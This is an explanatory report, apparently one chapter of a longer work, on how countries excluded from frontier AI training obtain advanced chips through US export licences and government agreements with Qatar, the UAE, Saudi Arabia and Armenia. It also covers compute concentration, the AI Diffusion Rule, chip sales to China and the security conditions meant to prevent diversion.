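# How countries excluded from frontier AI training take part in global AI supply through partnerships

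## What it means to be excluded from frontier AI training

Frontier training means building an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. It requires very large clusters of specialised chips, and only a small number of companies do it, nearly all of them American or Chinese. A country is excluded if its own institutions cannot do frontier training, either because a law or an agreement stops them or because they lack the chips, money or skills. Most of the world is excluded by this definition. A leading country is one whose companies do frontier training and which controls inputs that others depend on, currently only the United States and China. Excluded countries still use AI, and many of them supply something that the leading countries need.

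### Training at the frontier

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the computation that finds good values for them. The developer feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats the process many times. Running the finished model for a user, called inference, takes a tiny fraction of that computing per request. So a country may have plenty of machines for inference but far too few to train a frontier model.

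Ten years ago a developer could train a leading model on a handful of graphics processors. Training one now takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), and performance depends heavily on how fast those chips can exchange results. Fifty thousand chips divided among fifty universities would therefore not do the same work as fifty thousand in one place.

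Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the output of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia first shipped in 2022. The largest AI data centre in the world, in Tennessee, has a capacity of about 1,475,000 units, according to the November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. SpaceXAI owns the chips there, and other users include Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million units, most of them used outside the frontier developers.

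The computing capacity needed to catch up also keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The builders of the largest sites go from empty land to a working facility in under two years. If a government set out today to match Colossus 2 and took two years, and the trend held, the record would by then be about eleven times today's, and the new national cluster would have less than a tenth of the leading site's capacity. The trend may well slow, since money and electricity are finite, but it would have to slow a great deal before catching up became easy.

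Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes for itself. All other countries together got less than a fifth. The American share is rising, and reached 78 per cent of newly acquired capacity in the first half of 2026, according to a report based on the same data by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18 per cent, but many of its chips are slower models. These estimates rely on customs records, which smuggling can distort, so the Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones.

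Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes roughly a quarter to Google alone. Some of these companies' machines are in other countries, so a country can host a data centre without controlling it.

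### From minerals to applications

The AI value chain is the sequence of income-earning work that runs from minerals and chips through data centres and model training to applications. It begins with refined materials such as high-purity silicon, copper, gallium and the rare earths. Many countries mine the ores, but China leads in refining, by a very wide margin for gallium and the rare earths.

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and different countries dominate them. Nvidia and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China design the circuits. TSMC of Taiwan prints Nvidia's circuits on silicon, and the Chinese company SMIC, which cannot pack transistors as densely, prints Huawei's. The printing depends on lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the part of the chip that calculates. Epoch AI's *AI chip components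 documentation* describes it as stacks of specialised memory that feed data to the computing cores, and South Korean companies lead in making it. A packaging plant joins the pieces into one unit, and 何 notes that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. The finished chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), demand still exceeds supply. Because a shortage at any one step holds up the whole product, ASML gives the Netherlands a strong position in AI even though the country trains no frontier models.

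Next, a data centre operator installs the chips in servers, wires them together, and provides cooling and as much electricity as a small city uses. The United States leads by a long way. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the roughly 60 giant sites that were running or under construction in July 2026. That count comes from an Epoch database that covers less than half of the world's AI computing power, even after a later expansion, and may miss Chinese sites more often than American ones. Organisations in other countries mostly rent data centre capacity. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), published by the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

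Model training is even more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated computing used to train frontier models, according to a chart in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* based on Epoch's database of notable models. The database includes only selected models, and a modest national model would hardly show up in it, but this does little to weaken the conclusion about frontier models.

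At the far end of the chain, developers sell access to their models over the internet or release the parameters for others to download. Other companies use these models to build applications, such as a translation service, a tool for reading X-rays or a bank's help desk. American companies earn most of the income at this end. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Applications need local languages, local data and local customers, so newcomers are probably least disadvantaged in building them, though they still have to pay the companies further up the chain.

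### Exclusion by cost, by treaty and by law

Cost keeps out the largest number of countries. Researchers at the University of Oxford, whose analysis the ITU cites, found that only 32 countries hosted data centres with the computing power for advanced AI development, and that more than 150 had none. India had at least five of these data centres and Japan at least four. Africa and South America had almost none.

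By a rough estimate, a buyer would need about 590,000 recent Nvidia chips such as the B200 to match Colossus 2. Each does the work of about 2.5 H100s, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). At $20,000 apiece, which is a low guess, the chips would cost about $12 billion, before any land, buildings or power plant. Several dozen countries have an annual GDP smaller than that. The expense strains even the leading companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five big American cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow within months.

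"Cost" only loosely describes why some countries are excluded. Germany and Japan could pay for a frontier cluster, and no American law forbids them from having one. Yet neither has a company among the frontier developers, partly because specialists are scarce, electricity is expensive and no domestic firm is willing to risk that much money on a model.

A treaty could exclude countries that have both the money and the chips for frontier training. No treaty does so today, but under some proposals states would agree to limit or forgo such training. A state that signed could ask for something in return for giving up training it might otherwise have done. By contrast, no one owes a country compensation for being too poor to train, and export controls don't require the consent of the countries they target.

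Exclusion by law currently comes mainly from American export controls. The United States can impose them because American companies design the best chips, and because its rules also apply to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, such as an advanced chip, to a given buyer abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for chips after consulting other departments. The seller applies for the licence, while the foreign buyer supplies documents and waits for a decision.

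Officials first assess the item. For AI chips, they mainly use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Officials next consider the destination and the buyer. The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the list of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They treat Macau, a Chinese territory, the same way for chips. Officials check where the buyer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters as well as where the chips are going, so they treat chips for a Malaysian data centre owned by a Beijing company as having a Chinese buyer.

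Each combination of item and buyer falls under a review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a strong reason in its favour. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. A presumption of denial is not a ban, but it discourages applications. The Bureau therefore expected about 100 more applications a year when it moved some sales to China to case-by-case review, as it explains in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A licence can carry conditions on who may use the chips and for what, and the government can later suspend or revoke it.

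US licensing extends beyond the embargoed countries. From October 2023, buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates needed licences for the best chips. They did not face a presumption of denial, but they faced delays and did not know how many chips Washington would allow.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a single global scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands, could buy chips without restriction. The D:5 countries and Macau remained shut out. All other countries fell in between, including India, Israel, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and several European Union members, such as Poland.

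The White House announced caps on how many advanced processors buyers in middle-tier countries could acquire. Ordinary buyers in one country could together acquire the equivalent of 50,000 processors, or 100,000 if their government signed an arrangement aligning its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with those of the United States. An order of up to roughly 1,700 processors needed no licence and did not count against the cap. A company that met strict security standards could apply for trusted status, which would let it buy up to 320,000 over two years.

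Trusted companies from the United States and the allied countries, mainly the big American cloud firms, were eligible for a further status that let them build abroad within limits. The law firm Wiley Rein summarised these limits in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). A company with this status could place at most 7 per cent of its computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and at most 25 per cent in all of those countries together. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total at home. The White House said the purpose was to spread American technology "while keeping frontier training at home".

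The rule covered models as well as chips. Developers would have needed a licence to export the parameters of a closed model, one whose parameters are kept private, if training it had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. Exceptions eased this requirement for companies from the allied countries, but officials would have refused licences by default for most other destinations. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were exempt.

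Under a cap of 50,000 chips, a country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could have trained a model at the rule's own threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that, so reaching the threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days. By the same arithmetic, Colossus 2 would need two days. The cap would therefore have permitted a respectable national model by the standards of early 2025, but the country would then have fallen further behind every few months.

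None of this took effect in practice. Most of the duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Allied governments and American AI companies had objected from the start, arguing that the scheme would hurt competitiveness and innovation. The idea of a bargain survives, with governments getting more chips if they bring their own controls into line with Washington's.

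### China without the best chips

A country can evidently train frontier models even when a supplier withholds its best chips. China has been the main target of American chip controls since October 2022, yet Chinese companies still do frontier training and have released open-weight models that people use worldwide.

Part of the explanation is that China makes its own chips. Cottier and Bye studied a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in the country. They counted the cooling units on the buildings in satellite photographs, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used this to infer the site's electrical capacity. Combining that with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they concluded that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model were running there. Tens of thousands of chips are enough for a frontier training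 run, so the site is large enough judging by the number of chips alone.

The chips are slow, though. Together they amount to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put this at 7 per cent of Colossus 2, though the share is between 5 and 6 per cent using Epoch's later figure for Colossus 2. The gap is similar at the national level. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia, and that Huawei's flagship has about one-seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300. Combining these estimates puts the computing power of Huawei's output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030.

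Foreign chips, some of them imported illegally, fill part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing power. An estimate that large complicates any claim that China has managed without American hardware. Export controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers but have not stopped training.

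Few other countries could repeat this. China had a large chip industry before the controls took effect, as well as abundant electricity, a huge home market and many trained engineers. Iran and North Korea, which are in the same Country Group, have nothing comparable.

### American chip sales to China since January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security partly reopened the Chinese market by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to users in China or Macau. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, about a third above the H100's, and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, but Nvidia's newest chips exceed them.

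Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from buyers in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips meant for American users. For each chip model, the total computing power sold to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States since launch.

An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, inside the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. The buyer may not be a military or military-intelligence user, and may not give such users access over the internet. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer verifies who its own customers are (its know-your-customer checks). It must also name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.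 A Chinese cloud company that rents out the chips needs the Bureau's agreement to give models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application.

The easing covers only exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau, so chips from a packaging plant in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, and the easing does not apply to Russia or Iran.

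On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under export-control law to publish the licensing records. Sellers had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau had approved more than 879,000 of them, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as Reuters reported in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

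All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The licence conditions use a separate legal definition of a military user, so a company on the list can still qualify. This is a large part of Mast's objection. His committee also alleges that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling.

The US records of AI chip approvals for China are labelled "Approved, not shipped", and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that they do not confirm any deliveries. If all of the approved chips arrived and most were about as fast as an H100, they would add roughly two-fifths to the computing power China had at the end of 2025, but would equal only about 60 per cent of what is installed in one data centre in Tennessee.

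A licensing decision in Washington changes how much AI training Chinese companies can do, but it would change very little for Kenya or Peru, which would still lack the billions of dollars, the power stations and the engineers. Countries in that position have to look to the other stages of the AI supply chain, and to what the leading countries want from them, to work out what they can sell, buy, learn and secure.

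## Government agreements that supply advanced chips

If a country can afford advanced chips but has no licence to import them, its government can negotiate with Washington. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Armenia and Qatar have done so since May 2025. In each case, American officials promised to allow exports of a certain number of chips, and companies or investors then paid for them. The Next Web's *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* likens an export licence to a visa rather than a subsidy, because officials can grant, withhold or delay it without a new law or any spending.

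Germany and Japan don't need a government agreement to obtain advanced AI chips. American rules nominally require a licence to send these chips to any country, but the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the requirement only for certain groups of countries, and for companies based in or owned from Macau or an arms-embargoed country, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Buyers in the Gulf states and Armenia, among other places, still need permission or a special exemption.

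### Qatar's agreement, step by step

When President Trump visited Qatar in May 2025, the two governments announced an economic partnership with a headline value of at least $1.2 trillion. The chips took another eighteen months. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, alongside Israel, the UAE and other partners. The declaration is an American-led accord on protecting AI supply chains and critical infrastructure, and is part of Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative.

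The chip agreement followed eight days later, when the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. In the title of the Department's announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), SI stands for Super Intelligence, the name US government documents now use for advanced AI. That same week, at a regular round of talks in Washington, the two governments signed a separate agreement on AI cooperation and a memorandum on critical minerals. Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026) describes the AI agreement as a way to ease access to technology and encourage investment in both directions.

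The limit of 300,000 applies to the number of chips, not their computing power, and the Department did not specify a chip model. If Qatar fills its allowance in 2028 with that year's best chips, it will get much more computing power than if it bought the same number today.

Under the allowance, up to 100,000 chips may go to QAI, the Qatari state's AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. QAI can decide, within the security terms, what to run on its own chips and whom to serve. American companies make these decisions for the other chips, and Qatar takes part as host and perhaps as a customer.

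Under an agreement to authorise exports, a government promises to license them, but companies still have to apply for the licences, order the chips and pay for them. The Department values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". Even $20 billion would be about $67,000 a chip, so the figure probably covers complete servers and networking equipment. At that price, QAI's share alone would cost nearly $7 billion.

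Delivery also depends on having buildings ready with enough power and cooling. In October 2026, before the November chip agreement, QAI arranged for MEEZA, a Qatari data-centre company, to house its first machines, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). The companies described the chips as the most advanced that the building could take but did not say how many there were. Evidently QAI could obtain some advanced hardware without the agreement, which matters mainly for scale.

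Buyers also depend on the supplier, since a licence does not guarantee that Nvidia will supply the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and later returned. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) described the turmoil as a threat to Gulf plans that rely heavily on the company's products.

As the last step, the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance with the agreement's security requirements for as long as the arrangement runs. These requirements cover physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks.

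### The Saudi and Emirati approvals of November 2025

Qatar's neighbours had gone through the same sequence a year earlier, with much smaller numbers at the licensing stage. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that deals the United States announced during Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025 might allow the UAE and Saudi Arabia to import more than a million advanced chips. The UAE's share was up to 500,000 a year, five times an earlier proposal, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Trump and the UAE's president also announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. A consortium led by G42, the main Emirati AI company, was to provide the first gigawatt.

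Little happened for months. AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, from an institute that studies the Gulf states, mentions China's role in the region and resistance inside the American bureaucracy as explanations for the delay. G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, got their first approvals on 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. Each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

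These approvals are stricter than Qatar's because the word "equivalent" limits computing power, measured against a named chip, so a company that buys a faster model gets fewer chips. The Department also made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements that it did not publish. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argued that the Department should publish them so that chipmakers and data-centre operators would know what standard to build to.

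An allowance of 35,000 chips is small compared with half a million a year. AGSI says Washington may have kept the first allotment small to preserve leverage over what came next. It might equally have agreed privately to a longer schedule. The later treatment of the UAE fits either explanation.

### The UAE's approved list of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to a published list of recipients in the UAE. The list includes Emirati government agencies, among them the armed forces, as well as G42 and its affiliate Core42. It also includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule doesn't cap the number of chips, so G42, which was limited to 35,000 eight months earlier, can import as many as it can buy and power.

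Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. A company can ask the Bureau to add it to the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. This is faster than ordinary licensing, which can take months, and it leaves the decision to very few officials.

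G42 and Core42 hold their places only until 6 April 2027, unless they become American companies by then or apply again. G42 plans to become an American company owned mainly by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. If the plan goes ahead, the UAE will have secured chips for its national AI company by giving up majority ownership of it.

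### Chips in the Armenia–Azerbaijan settlement

Armenia had no sovereign wealth fund to offer. On 4 September 2026, Robbie Whelan reported in The Wall Street Journal that American negotiators had used the promise of Nvidia chips to help bring about a preliminary peace agreement between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had fought for decades over Nagorno-Karabakh. The leaders of both countries had met Trump in Washington on 8 August 2025 to conclude the agreement.

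Armenpress' *Pashinyan has clear public mandate to establish peace with Azerbaijan* relays Whelan's account, which draws on people involved in the negotiations and a June 2025 document by the team of Steve Witkoff, the American special envoy. The document set out plans to support Armenia's technology sector as part of the peace process, and to license chips for a data centre that the company Firebird was building at Hrazdan. Firebird had first applied for about 6,000 chips, and Washington allowed tens of thousands more after the agreement.

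The document dates from two months before the summit, so it is better evidence than later recollections that American officials planned to use the chips as an inducement. It is harder to establish how much the chips influenced Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. His spokesperson called the memorandum on semiconductors and AI one of several "important peace dividends", but said that peace had been the government's main promise anyway. According to JAMnews' *Armenia is building AI factory with Nvidia chips*, American officials thought Pashinyan needed visible economic gains to offset the political damage a settlement would do him at home. The chips may therefore have made an agreement easier to defend without being the reason for it.

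Azerbaijan got no comparable offer. The United States suspended a restriction on aid to the country, and the international body that had mediated the conflict ended that process, as Azerbaijan had long wanted. An aide to the Azerbaijani president told the Journal, "We won the war and also wanted to achieve peace." A later charter between the two countries mentions AI data centres but gives no quantities, companies or dates.

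The memorandum with Armenia on AI and semiconductors runs for one year, and cooperation is expected to continue for another three, according to OC Media. Nobody has published the conditions of the export licence. The Commerce Department has not said whether it can make a licence depend on a diplomatic outcome, or what would happen to the chips if the peace collapsed.

### Chips announced, licensed and installed

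Headlines about these agreements mix three quantities: the number of chips politicians announce, the number the Commerce Department authorises, and the number in operation. The last is by far the hardest to find out.

Armenia is the only one of the four countries with figures for chips pledged, licensed and running. *US Promised Armenia Nvidia Chips* (Ostiller, 2026) reports a pledge of about 70,000 chips. JAMnews counts about 6,000 licensed at first and another 41,000 after the summit. When the data centre opened in August 2026, slightly more than 6,000 chips were running, less than a tenth of the pledge. The Armenian government expects more than 100,000 by the end of 2027, about twice the roughly 47,000 that JAMnews counts as licensed.

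The evidence from the Gulf is fragmentary. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a system built with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, was serving Humain's customers by August 2026. In the UAE, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reports an expansion by Aleria, a company other than G42. The expansion includes a new data centre in the United States, so some of the 16,000 chips may not be in the UAE.

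| Country | Announced | Authorised | Reported as installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Department has agreed to authorise the full amount | First QAI machines under way; number unpublished |
| UAE | Up to 500,000 a year | 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; no stated limit for listed recipients since July 2026 | 16,000 at Aleria, perhaps partly abroad |
| Saudi Arabia | Part of a joint total of over 1 million with the UAE | 35,000 for Humain | AMD system in service; number unpublished |
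| Armenia | About 70,000 | About 47,000 | Slightly more than 6,000 |

The missing chips may still arrive, since data centres take time to build and a buyer has no reason to take delivery before the power is on. Humain announced an expansion in October 2026 and planned to start installing Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the GB300, in the last quarter of that year. That is about twelve months after its approval, though it may have received other chips sooner.

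Chips lose value once faster ones go on sale, so a government that negotiates for 35,000 of the best chips and receives them a year and a half later gets less value than it bargained for. Soliman argues that Washington should therefore define the time between approval and delivery.

Some large figures do not fit any of these columns. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) adds this to Qatar's 300,000, but the Israeli figure is a company's sales forecast, while the Qatari figure is a government's limit on sales.

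### How much electricity the chips would draw

Published plans allow roughly 2 to 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, networking and the rest of the server. Soliman puts a gigawatt of capacity at roughly 500,000 chips, or 2 kilowatts each. Humain expects about 27,000 chips in an 84-megawatt expansion, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), or about 3.1 kilowatts each. Armenia's first phase has 6,000 chips and 18 megawatts, or about 3 kilowatts each. The higher figures probably include some spare capacity, and newer chips also draw more power.

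If each chip draws 2 to 3.1 kilowatts, 35,000 chips would draw 70 to 109 megawatts. QAI's 100,000 chips would draw 200 to 310 megawatts, and all 300,000 chips in Qatar would draw 600 to 930 megawatts.

Matching Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, would take about 590,000 chips of this generation, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts at the lower rate. G42 and Humain are each allowed about 6 per cent of that number of chips, and QAI about 17 per cent. The whole Qatari allowance, spread over several operators and two years, is about half of that number.

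The allowances look large compared with the national caps of 50,000 or 100,000 processors in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. If those caps are counted in H100s, the 35,000 newer chips in G42's first approval are equivalent to about 87,500, so one company nearly reached the higher cap for a whole country. QAI's share is two and a half times that cap.

### Whether such an agreement permits frontier training

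The published terms for Qatar and the UAE do not forbid training large models. Whether the chips would be enough to train frontier models depends on how fast the computing power required for that training grows.

G42's 35,000 chips would have slightly more computing power than Huawei's campus at Horinger. If each company ran all its chips together at 40 per cent efficiency, G42 would reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, and QAI, with 100,000 chips, in about 12. Either company could train a serious model by the standard of early 2025.

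The largest AI sites will have grown by the time Qatar has its full allowance of chips. If the computing power of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, 100,000 chips of today's speed will equal only about 1.5 per cent of it at the end of 2028. Qatar could raise that share by buying later models, since its limit applies to the number of chips and not their speed. The share would also be higher if the largest sites grew more slowly. But Qatar would need several improvements at once to keep pace with the leaders.

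QAI also wants to use its chips to serve businesses. It told customers in October 2026 that it wanted to start doing so quickly, and a chip running a bank's help desk cannot be used for training at the same time. A hardware agreement also does not supply engineers who know how to run a training job across tens of thousands of chips.

American companies could use their 200,000 chips in Qatar for frontier training, but the resulting model would belong to an American company. Qatar would still be an excluded country because its own institutions would not have trained anything. The UAE may end up in a similar position on a larger scale. At Soliman's rate, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 500,000 chips, roughly 85 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. If G42 becomes an American company, the UAE will host a frontier-scale site, but Emiratis will own little of it.

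These agreements can therefore remove the legal barriers a country faces, at least up to the number of chips allowed, but they leave much of the barrier of cost and skill in place. The chips allowed may still be enough for a country that wants to run AI services or train a capable model in its own language.

### What the United States received

The largest figures on the American side of the exchange are investment pledges, which are also the least reliable. The Commerce Department cites $1.2 trillion for Qatar, but Middle East Online's *Qatar-US talks reinforce defence ties, economic cooperation* reports economic agreements worth more than $240 billion from the same visit, about a fifth as much. One of these agreements is a $96 billion order for 210 Boeing aircraft, which Qatar Airways presumably wanted for reasons unrelated to chips. The Department also mentions the American trade surplus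 with Qatar, but that surplus goes back to 2003, so it can hardly count as payment for chips in 2026.

Saudi Arabia's crown prince promised to invest $1 trillion in the American economy during the visit on which Humain got its approval. The visit also produced a defence agreement, a purchase of F-35 fighters and hundreds of tanks, and a joint venture to refine rare earths. Because chips were only one part of these agreements, outsiders cannot tell what the Saudis would have withheld without them.

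The UAE made a more specific commitment. The May 2025 framework requires it to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States, and it reaffirmed this commitment when the Department of Commerce eased export controls in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that later rounds of licences would depend on how those investments went.

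Military help was also a major factor in the Emirati case. The Bureau justified the July change partly by the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and it eased controls on military equipment and chips at the same time. The Jerusalem Post reports, again citing the Journal, that Emirati officials took their request straight to the White House after the operation began. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner of the United States.

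Qatar's military contribution was separate from the chip agreement. In May 2025, the two governments signed a statement of intent on more than $38 billion in potential investments, including a share of the costs of the American air base at Al Udeid, according to the *Joint Statement on the Seventh Qatar-United States Strategic Dialogue* from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Other gains are political. Armenia at least began to make peace. Qatar and the UAE joined the San Francisco Declaration and accepted American security terms in their own data centres. American chipmakers also gain sales, the only return that follows more or less automatically from supplying the chips.

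### Arguments over the exchange

Soliman argues that the agreements help the United States compete with China. On this view, the United States stays ahead by adding as much computing capacity as it can, at home and among its partners, and the Gulf has the money to build quickly. American companies can also serve customers in Asia and Africa from sites in the Gulf, and a region that builds on American chips stays tied to American suppliers. Supporters of the Emirati agreement similarly argued in Tom's Hardware that embedding American technology early will make it harder for Huawei to enter the market.

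Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale, because export controls hold back Chinese production. A Gulf government that threatened to switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would struggle to get 100,000 chips, let alone 500,000 a year. The article argues that Washington has the stronger bargaining position and should use it to win concessions and steer Gulf capital towards American priorities, but it does not oppose the agreements.

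The main criticism, made by Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, is that it was unclear what the United States got in return for loosening controls on the UAE. The administration's answer is the support in the war, matching investments and promise to prevent diversion listed above.

The answer is only partly convincing. The UAE had already helped in the war when the Bureau changed the rule, so the change looks more like a reward than a trade. A reward can still be worth giving if it encourages the next partner to help. The UAE made its investment commitment in 2025 and only repeated it in July. Only the pressure on G42 to become American looks new, and it would be a substantial concession if the company did so. G42 has its chips until April 2027 whether or not it becomes American.

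A related worry is that Washington gave up leverage when it stopped requiring listed recipients to get a licence for each shipment. Under that requirement, officials could hold back the next shipment if the promised investments did not appear. The expiry date restores some of this leverage over G42 and Core42, but it does not apply to the Emirati government agencies on the list. The Department has kept both a ceiling and an end year for Qatar. It may have learned from the criticism, or it may have had less reason to reward Qatar.

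Other objections concern conflicts of interest and security. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress from California, said the Emirati change "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme", because of financial ties between Trump and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a good partner in a war does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure. The Bureau answers that it has its own export control officer in the UAE, and that the country has built one of the region's better systems for controlling sensitive trade.

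Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if the governments published their terms. No annual count of chips delivered exists for any of the four countries. Comparing such a count with the dollars actually invested would show within a year or two whether the UAE is meeting its commitments.

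## Security conditions and the risk of chip diversion

Diversion means passing controlled chips, or computing time on them, to an unauthorised buyer. Fear of diversion is a main reason American officials hesitate to send advanced chips even to friendly countries. That fear is reasonable if Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling into China are even roughly right. A partner that wants chips therefore has to give assurances about its buildings, customers and owners.

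### What a supplier asks for

Advanced chips are small, expensive and still valuable outside the data centre, so suppliers expect operators to control who enters the building and to keep an inventory that inspectors can check against the machines. Physical security also protects the models, because a thief who copies a closed model's parameters gets the product of the whole training run.

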